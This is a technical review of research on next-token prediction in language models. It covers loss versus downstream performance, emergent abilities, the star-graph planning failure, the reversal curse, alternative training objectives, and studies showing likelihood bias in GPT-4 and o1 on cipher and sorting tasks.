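In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that models with nearly the same prediction loss can perform differently on other tasks. They trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text, which they generated from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. A model with 235 million parameters reached 3.204 with ordinary training. A second model of the same design reached 3.206 with an extra training objective that made it less useful for other tasks. A simple classifier that used the first model's internal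 numbers scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another. With the second model's numbers, it scored 83.1% and 42.3%.

They also tested a hypothetical model whose internal representation was the true word probabilities. It had the lowest possible loss, but the classifier scored only 71.2% and 39.7%. Saunshi and colleagues had likewise found that GPT-2's internal representation worked better for classification than its word probabilities, a result their theorem did not explain.

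Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to what they call flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and the sabotaged one 50.2%, and the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the sabotaged model's parameters. The team proves, under some assumptions, that the randomness in standard training moves a model towards flatter regions once its loss has reached the minimum. Larger models can reach flatter regions, which fits the team's finding that they did 2.0 to 6.9 points better than smaller models at the same loss.

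Mayilvahanan and colleagues found almost no effect of size, but they measured predictions rather than internal representations, and their models were not close to the lowest possible loss, which models trained on web text rarely approach. The result therefore proves that loss can't determine everything about a model, but it doesn't show how much models with the same loss differ in practice.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a difference of this kind in a real language model. They instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before tuning, the model kept improving on every task they tested, up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval,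 a test of responses to requests, and about 2% lower on ARC. The 3-trillion-token version was only about as good as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

All these versions came from a single run in which the learning rate changed over time, so they differed in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters. The noise worsened predictions of web text more in models that had been pretrained longer. At first the model improved faster than this damage grew, so longer pretraining still helped the noisy model. Beyond some point the damage grew faster, and the noisy model got worse.

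Fine-tuning at the same learning rate also did more damage to the models with longer pretraining. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not on others. A lower rate preserved more of what the model had learned in pretraining but could leave it worse at the new task.

Springer and colleagues did not find the problem in OLMo-7B, which was also pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, against about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the problem depends on this ratio, which the experiments don't establish, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point as OLMo-1B at about 21 trillion tokens. Developers already train models at ratios not far from OLMo-1B's. Meta trained its open model Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The experiments did not test whether reinforcement learning does the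 same damage.

Liu and colleagues found that extra pretraining helped models that had already reached the lowest possible loss on artificial text. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, since pretraining on web text rarely reaches the lowest possible loss.

A more extreme case comes from chemistry. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in masked symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then used the models' internal numbers to predict chemical properties. The loss fell throughout training, but on 26 of 36 tasks the predictions tended to get worse. Performance peaked before the model had gone through its training data once. The flatness measure didn't reliably predict the results either. Molecules are very different from ordinary text, but the case shows that a model's loss can keep improving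 while the model becomes less useful for tasks that need information the training objective does not reward.

### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A steadily falling loss would then not indicate what the next model will be able to do.

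In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, a test accepts an answer only if all ten are right, and errors at different tokens are independent. The table shows what happens as a model improves.

| Accuracy on each token | Answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
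| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 on each token raises the test score by 11 points, while going from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it by about 80. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would have seen steady progress. In general, the error on an answer of $\ell$ tokens is about $1-e^{-\ell L}$, where $L$ is the loss per token. Gadre and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their curve, with $\epsilon = k = 1$ and $\gamma = \ell$. For longer answers, the loss must be lower before the error starts to fall, and the error then falls more steeply.

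Any pass mark can produce a sudden jump in test results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's underlying score rises gradually but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. The jump still matters to someone who needs a complete answer, such as a phone number or a working program, but a tester who had tracked the underlying score could have predicted it.

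Some jumps in task performance remain when researchers change how they score it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points in pretraining on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The same was true of the probability given to the correct option, and of the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Neither of these two measures has a pass/fail cutoff, so the scoring can't have created the jump.

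The models may have learned to connect each option with its letter, rather than suddenly acquiring a lot of knowledge. Making that connection would improve their results on nearly every question at once, whichever scoring method the tester used.

Separate skills can also improve at different times while the overall loss falls smoothly. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed this for grammar, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. For each pair, the study calculated

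$$m=\log P(\text{grammatical})-\log P(\text{ungrammatical}),$$

which can change by any amount and has no threshold. Different points of grammar improved at different stages of training, and for most of them $m$ rose over the same period as accuracy. The training loss showed no sign of when each improvement would begin, because it averages over everything the model is learning.

Chance also affects whether performance seems to jump as models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on many small models trained to add numbers, using different random seeds to set the starting parameters and other details of training. At many model sizes, the results on longer numbers than those in training fell into two groups, one good and one poor. If a researcher trains one model of each size, the results will seem to jump when a model from the good group follows one from the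 poor group. With other seeds, the same task can appear to improve smoothly.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness within training. It examined ten training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, in the open Pythia family. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable times, when a model learned to use the earlier tokens that a task required. Larger models were more likely to learn this, so an average over many runs can rise gradually even when individual runs improve abruptly.

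Changing the score therefore removes some jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reaches the same conclusion and adds that researchers still can't say which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

Because of this randomness, two models trained on the same text may have almost the same loss and still differ on a task, since only one has learned the pattern the task requires. Lourie, Cho and colleagues account for this by claiming only that models with equal loss have a similar distribution of abilities. A developer may therefore need more than one training run of each design to compare them on a single task.

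## Small training experiments that isolate next-word prediction

Finished models usually differ in training text, size and later training, so comparing them rarely shows what effect the training objective had. In a small experiment, a researcher can generate the training text by rule, train one model by next-token prediction and another with a different objective, and keep everything else the same. The researcher also knows the right answer to every test item and whether the item appeared in training. If only the second model succeeds, the task was learnable and the first model failed because of its objective.

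A small training experiment can't show how often the same failure occurs in a large model trained on web text. The large model may have learned the missing skill from other text, or ordinary writing may seldom create the conditions for the failure. Some of the experiments below fine-tune a pretrained model on artificial text instead of training one from scratch. Their results are harder to interpret because nobody has a full list of the skills the model already had.

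### Finding a path through a star-shaped graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that is easy for a person. Several chains of numbered nodes lead out from a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, followed by the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one chain. It must write the path from the centre to the goal.

Suppose the centre is node 7, one branch runs 7, 3, 8, 5, the other runs 7, 4, 9, 2, and the goal is 2. Working backwards is simple because only one connection leads to each node on the path, so 2 leads back to 9, then 4, then the centre. Working forwards, the model must choose between 3 and 4 at the start, and the right choice depends on where each branch ends.

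With teacher forcing, the model sees the true path so far at every step of training. To predict 9, it only has to find the connection that starts at 4, and to predict 2, the one that starts at 9, so it can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later steps have almost no loss left, so it learns nothing more from them. It still has to learn to choose between 3 and 4. To do that by a general rule, it must carry out the whole chain of backward steps internally, and a chain with one wrong step predicts no better than a guess. Training therefore doesn't reward a partly correct method. With 10 candidate operations for each of four steps, a learner might have to search 10,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan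 argue that the search grows exponentially with path length, but they acknowledge an exception that could apply here. The backward step is the same each time, so a learner inclined to reuse one operation would have only 10 candidates to try.

Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of test graphs for which GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, wrote the whole path correctly.

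| Branches | Nodes in each path | Guessing a branch | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | No revealed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, accuracy was close to one divided by the number of branches. A small transformer and a Mamba model, both trained from scratch, did no better.

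Writing the path backwards, from goal to centre, removes the hard choice, because only one connection leads into each node. With the path reversed, GPT-2 Large solved every graph, and the models trained from scratch solved all but the 20-branch one. This shows that the models could learn the backward step, but not that they could work through the whole chain before writing anything.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested that directly in the other control by replacing the true path in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. With this change, GPT-2 Large solved four of the six graph shapes they tried. On the five-branch graph, it learned the later nodes first and worked back towards the centre. So a pretrained model, at least, could learn the first choice once the shortcut was gone. Of the models trained from scratch, only the transformer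 solved any graph, and it solved only the simplest one. In most of the failures, the models could not even fit the training examples.

The first choice is hard to learn by itself. GPT-2 Large trained to predict only the first node after the centre still scored 50.2% with two branches and 18.9% with five. So the shortcut hurts performance by removing the help that the later nodes would have given, rather than by making the first choice harder to learn, for instance by steering the model towards a bad solution.

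### Accumulating errors

In the star graph, the model goes wrong at its first choice and then makes almost no further mistakes. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, the models followed that branch to its end at least 95.9% of the time, except on the 20-branch graph. When given the correct first node, a small transformer nearly always completed the path, even with 40 nodes. An older worry about language models is that small errors build up as they write. The transformer's chance of a perfect path did fall exponentially with length, as this predicts, but errors at each step were so rare that the fall hardly mattered.

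Accumulating errors become less of a problem as a model improves. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer, cutting the error rate per token from 0.01 to 0.0001 would raise the share of flawless answers from 13% to 98%. But more training of the same kind may not help a model that fails to learn the first choice. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy on a two-branch graph at every amount of training data they tried.

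Checking and backtracking can correct a model's occasional mistakes, but they don't give it a better plan if it never learned to make the first choice. A program could try every branch of a star graph and see which one reaches the goal, but the program would then be doing the planning instead of the model.

### How far the star-graph result reaches

The failure is well established. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level accuracy on star graphs of several sizes. But next-token prediction alone doesn't cause the failure in every version of the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, and that part of the difficulty comes from how the task is represented. Several types of model did better when training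 included the same graph with different goals.

Huang and colleagues changed the graph so that the path branches at every intermediate node, leaving two candidates for the next node. The model then can't use the shortcut of reading the next node off the previous one. Models trained with next-token prediction began to learn this task, and accuracy rose with more data and larger models. This supports the view that the shortcut caused the complete failure on star graphs.

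Addition is a milder case. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. It learned from fewer examples when it wrote the last digit first, as people do on paper. Hiding the earlier digits of the answer during training also helped, though less.

They did not test very large models and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They suspect it affects story-writing, because an author must often plan a twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it. A model given those scenes in training can predict the twist without learning to plan it. Nobody has tested this conjecture directly.

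The result also concerns what a model can work out before it writes the first token of its answer. A model that first writes out its reasoning can trace the path backwards from the goal and then copy it in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on worked steps as a remedy, but doubt that anyone can supply such steps for a task like writing a novel.

### The reversal curse

Next-token prediction also teaches facts in one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name first or always with the description first. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in both directions, using new wordings.

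| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order (%) | Accuracy in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

A model could have learned a little about the reverse direction without giving the right answer, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four model sizes. Adding more examples did not help, nor did including other facts in both orders. But the models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

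A simple explanation for the reversal curse is that training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the training loss does not depend on predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on forward facts leaves the weights for the reverse association at zero.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, but they cite work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found the same complete failure in models trained from scratch on artificial text. This suggests that the failure is not specific to fine-tuning.

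They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text and its later training may have discouraged answers about private people. But base Llama models, which had no such later training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

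Several remedies work by training on the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same computation as ordinary training, these models did far better on reversal tests. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different pretraining objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

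Ordinary text may also supply some of the missing links. *RECALL* (2025) found that phrases repeated in pretraining text can lead a model from later words back to earlier ones, without changing how the model is trained.

These successes don't mean that the models learn a fact as a single two-way relation. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the item it will later have to recall. The models also seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. A model that reversed every statement would make errors, such as inferring from "a whale is a mammal" that any mammal is a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only valid inverses, such as "parent of" and "child of".

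### Tasks with many right answers

The star graph has only one right path, but *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a model should produce many different valid answers that it has not seen before. One example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer must have "sneakers" in mind before choosing spies and shoes, although the word comes last.

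Their simplest task has this structure. A hidden network links parents to children, and each training example lists two children followed by their shared parent. The model must write new examples of the same kind. In another task, it must find three nodes that all connect to one another. In the remaining two, it must list connections that can be rearranged to form a circle or a line.

The score is the share of samples that are valid, distinct and absent from the training data. If 60 of 100 samples are valid, but 20 of those copy the training data and another 10 are duplicates, the score is 30%.

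The argument resembles the one about star graphs. A model that sees two children can easily predict their parent, so training does little to teach it to choose the parent first. Instead, it has to learn which children are siblings. If 10 parents have 100 children each, there are only 1,000 links between parents and children, but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings. Next-token prediction should therefore still work, but need much more data.

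The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, either on next-token prediction alone or on a mixture that also trained it to predict the whole example without seeing the earlier tokens. The mixture raised scores on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two that used a hidden network. The models trained only on next tokens lost most of their points by copying training examples. The researchers had chosen a learning rate that suited next-token prediction, so the comparison did not unfairly favour the mixture.

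In a transformer with 86 million parameters, the same change brought much smaller gains or none. A diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as a model trained on next-token prediction. Reversing the token order solved the star graph, but it would not help with three of the tasks because their tokens have no natural order.

The main results also depended on putting a random string before each training example and a new one before each test sample. Without these strings, the larger models produced almost no valid new answers. The results on news summaries were less encouraging than those on the artificial tasks. At equal quality, the larger models' summaries were slightly more varied after the mixed training on one dataset, but not always on the other. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or models that write out their reasoning.

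### Inserting a future goal

A developer can also keep next-token prediction and change the training text. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied part of the later path and placed it between two markers before the hard choice. In the earlier example, 9 would appear as a goal before the choice between 3 and 4. They trained the model on a mix of these altered examples and ordinary ones.

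On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 branches of five nodes, the accuracy of pretrained models rose from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100%, even when they wrote the path in the ordinary way, without a goal. On a graph with two branches of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at about 50% when the model wrote the path in the ordinary way. It rose to 91% when the model first wrote its own goal, provided that the position and length of the goals had varied during training.

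The method also helped models imitate an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph, raising accuracy on the largest graphs from 27% to 48%. These large gains came from changing only the data, but in both tasks the researchers knew roughly where a goal would be useful. That is harder to know in ordinary text, although they suggest choosing the positions at random.

### Predicting several tokens at once

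Multi-token prediction makes a model predict the next $k$ tokens from the same true text, with a separate output for each. The loss is

$$L_k=\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_k}{k},$$

where $\ell_m$ is the model's average loss on the token $m$ places ahead. With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. With $k=2$, the model in the star-graph example must predict 9 before it has seen 4, so it can't rely on the shortcut for that prediction. After training, it can still write one token at a time using only the first output.

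Huang and colleagues found that $k=2$ was enough for 100% accuracy on two branches of five nodes after 500,000 training graphs. They also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on an even smaller graph and proved that it learns to work backwards. The extra output trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads to it. Under ordinary training, the learning signals for the two layers are mixed, and the model did not learn this method.

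The benefit varied greatly between tasks. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a set of true-or-false values must satisfy every condition, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 28.2% with $k=2$ and 87.5% with $k=7$. On Countdown, where the model must find a calculation that reaches a target number, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Multi-token prediction does not always solve the star graph either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed on a graph with five branches of five nodes when using four outputs, while a method that predicts the order of upcoming tokens succeeded. Some differences between papers' results come from their data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that some researchers generate new graphs for every training step, while others reuse a fixed set of 200,000,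 which makes the task harder.

Ordinary pretraining is a more practical test. The team behind *KORMo* (2025), an open Korean and English model, compared the two objectives on a model with 1.33 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens of English web text. These are the scores in percent:

| Test | Next-token | Multi-token |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 65.24 | 49.12 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 70.24 | 61.53 |
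| HellaSwag | 37.86 | 29.57 |
| RACE | 31.77 | 26.51 |
| WinoGrande, choosing what a pronoun refers to | 52.96 | 51.62 |
| BoolQ | 56.54 | 58.81 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.00 | 27.60 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (first scoring method) | 19.95 | 25.70 |
| TruthfulQA (second scoring method) | 32.84 | 41.72 |
| Average | 43.38 | 41.35 |

The team suggests that multi-token prediction helped with multi-step reasoning and factual recall, but the scores don't support this well. Both BoolQ scores are below the 62.2% that a model would get by always giving the more common answer. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so both models scored close to chance. The TruthfulQA gains are larger, but a model that has learned less from the web may repeat fewer popular misconceptions. By contrast, the ordinary model did fairly well on ARC Easy, where the multi-token model scored 16 points lower.

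The KORMo team attributed the lower average to the small model and limited data, and kept next-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3, which uses multi-token prediction, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 250 times as many as in the KORMo comparison. Nagarajan and colleagues also saw gains mainly in the larger model. It is plausible that multi-token prediction helps only at scale, but the KORMo comparison can't establish this because it covers only one model size.

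### Predicting an internal representation

Models with almost the same prediction loss can have internal representations that differ in usefulness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, tried to improve those representations directly by adding a second objective. At each position, the numbers in the model's last layer must point in nearly the same direction as the numbers that one of its early layers computes for the next token. The total loss is

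$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{next-token}}+\lambda\,(1-\cos(\hat z_{t+1},z_{t+1})),$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the early layer's representation of the next token, $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the prediction of it from the last layer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new objective. The early layer's numbers reflect context, so "bank" gives a different target beside a river than in a sentence about loans.

In models with 1.9, 3 and 9 billion parameters, the average score over 13 tests rose by 0.8, 2.1 and 2.7 points. The largest model's average rose from 40.3% to 42.9%, with about 2% more training computation. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, rose from 15.3% to 21.0%.

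On five tests, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 21.1% with ordinary training and 23.6% with the new objective. When the target was the current token's representation instead of the next one's, the average fell to 18.8%. An objective that only pushed the representations of different tokens apart gave 20.8%. The benefit therefore seems to come from predicting something about the next token, rather than from just any added constraint on the representations. The experiments don't show that the method helps a model plan further ahead, since its target is still only one token away.

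### Filling in text in any order

Masked diffusion models can fill in later tokens before earlier ones. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps when the answer must appear before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, which generates text left to right, lost up to 67% of the accuracy it had when it reasoned first. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, lost at most 14%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored about 23% with the answer first and LLaDA about 55%.

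LLaDA first fixes the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. On easy sums it settled on the answer after about 10 of 256 steps, but on the hardest calculations it did so at about step 203, after filling in much of the reasoning. When restricted to working from left to right, it settled on those hard answers at about step 13. Even with the later answers, LLaDA got only one of the hardest problems right in that analysis.

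These are finished models with different training histories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from the weights of a left-to-right model, lost about 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K, which suggests that being able to fill in text in any order is not enough by itself. LLaDA's advantage also weakened on long outputs and when the answer was about as easy to predict as the reasoning, because nothing then led it to fill in the answer last.

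## Tests of whether likely wording still biases answers

Researchers can control the training text in small experiments. Outsiders can't do this for a finished model such as GPT-4, but they can control the questions. If training on web text still affects how a model answers, the model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived this prediction and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction).

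### Why the likelihood of an answer could matter

The main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has one correct reading, and a person who knows the rule can decode a meaningless message just as well as a meaningful one.

By Bayes' rule, choosing the most probable output for a given input means choosing the output with the largest value of

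$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

For a cipher, $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$ measures how well a proposed message fits the coded text, and $P(\text{output})$ is how likely that message is as ordinary writing. A model that had mastered the cipher would give every wrong message a fit of zero, so $P(\text{output})$ couldn't affect the result. A model that had only partly learned it would leave several messages possible, and the one most likely as ordinary writing would have an advantage.

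One test sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", which GPT-4 decoded as "a bridge of their own". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that position, and that the model's decoding of the cipher alone gives "owl" a probability of 0.98 and "own" 0.02. Combined, these make "own" about 20 times as likely as "owl". If the model decoded the cipher more accurately and gave "own" only 0.0001, "owl" would be about 10 times as likely as "own". So the bias should fade as a model gets better at a task, and reappear when the task gets harder.

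McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to predict that accuracy will fall when the answer is unlikely, though they don't claim that models carry it out. They also predict lower accuracy on rare tasks, because a model trained on few examples will estimate the fit less reliably. They expected unlikely inputs to reduce accuracy less, since models can usually apply what they have learned to new inputs.

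### Likely and unlikely answers

The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some words with unlikely ones that kept the grammar intact, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make the least likely set, which included "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The models wrote out their answers, so the competition between wordings that can distort multiple-choice scores doesn't apply here.

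GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the least likely ones. The table shows its percent accuracy on this task and four others. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". In the acronym task, the answers were common or rare words instead of sentences.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
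| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97 | 53 |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | 67 |

In the swapping task, the question and answer contain almost the same text, so their likelihoods are hard to separate. Further tests suggested that the answer's likelihood mattered more.

The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the scores, because a model that only found odd sentences difficult could get them wrong in any direction. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar-looking but implausible one, as with "owl", and both models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous lines. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start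 of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian argument predicts this, because a model that can't tell which message fits can rely only on how likely each message is in ordinary text.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five models and five tasks, the likelihood of the answer had a statistically significant effect in all but two cases. The exceptions were Gemini on cipher decoding, where it got everything wrong, and Claude 3 on acronyms.

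### Common and rare versions of a task

In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used. It decoded about half with a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers. At every other shift it scored below 3%. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4, the collection of web pages that McCoy and colleagues used to estimate frequency. They suggest that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents, but outsiders can't check this.

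Sorting provides a better-controlled comparison. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in the C4 corpus. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), and C4 contains about as many mentions of one as the other, so sorting in reverse isn't hard in itself.

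The model also multiplied by 9/5 and added 32 correctly 33% of the time, but never succeeded when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Telling the model this raised its accuracy, even though the instruction already contained the whole formula.

Unlikely inputs had a weaker effect than unlikely outputs, as the researchers expected. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in the cipher instead of decoding them, it got 21% of the likely ones and 11% of the least likely ones right. In the same kind of test with reversed sentences, Pig Latin and acronyms, the likelihood of the input made no significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy. Birthdays, which can't be worked out by a rule, were a large exception. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least.

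These results are good evidence that the five models had a bias towards likely text, but much weaker evidence that next-token prediction caused it. All five had been through post-training, and there was no comparison model with a different pretraining objective. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely wording, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better at common tasks.

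### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tests to a preview version from September 2024. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. In all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's likelihood, the model also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

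For o1, the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. When making acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. But near-perfect scores can hide a remaining difference. When sorting was made harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the sentences were likely, but did better with 13 when they were unlikely. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, despite the nearly equal scores.

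The reasoning is itself generated text, so it could have the same bias as any other output. Alternatively, o1 may have generated several answers and chosen the one that read most naturally. OpenAI showed users only the length of the reasoning, not its content, so the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### Tests since o1

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full set of tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The results for GPT-4 and o1 describe older models, and the size of the effect in current models is unknown. A few later studies cover parts of the question.

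Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared ciphers that hid English words with ciphers that hid nonsense words. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote out the letter substitutions before answering. These are its decoding scores in percent, with 25 texts of each kind:

| Hidden text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
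| Nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |

GPT-4o always gave a correct table of letter substitutions when asked, and every program it wrote for the task worked, so it could evidently state the rule. Musawi and Lu conclude that the model had memorised the coded forms of some English words. A bias towards likely output would produce the same pattern, and the way nonsense words break into tokens might too.

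They could also read the reasoning of two open models. QwQ-32B's reasoning often expressed doubt about its decoded nonsense because it wasn't English, and the model ran out of space before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning expressed similar doubts about the one nonsense message they tried, but the model decoded it correctly. It failed all five times they asked it to encode the same message. Twice it wrote "copthz" instead of "coptzh", which creates the common English letter pair "th". That looks like a bias towards familiar spelling, but five attempts at one message are too few to establish it.

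*Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating better instructions. The method helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones. The tests included some early reasoning models, such as o3-mini at a low reasoning setting. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models often decoded names wrongly under two more complex ciphers. This fits the prediction, because names are hard to guess from context. However, neither study varied how likely the answer was while keeping the task the same.

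Because o1 already made almost no mistakes with acronyms, a new test of current models would probably need to use harder tasks or compare how much reasoning the models do, as the o1 study did.

### When larger models did worse

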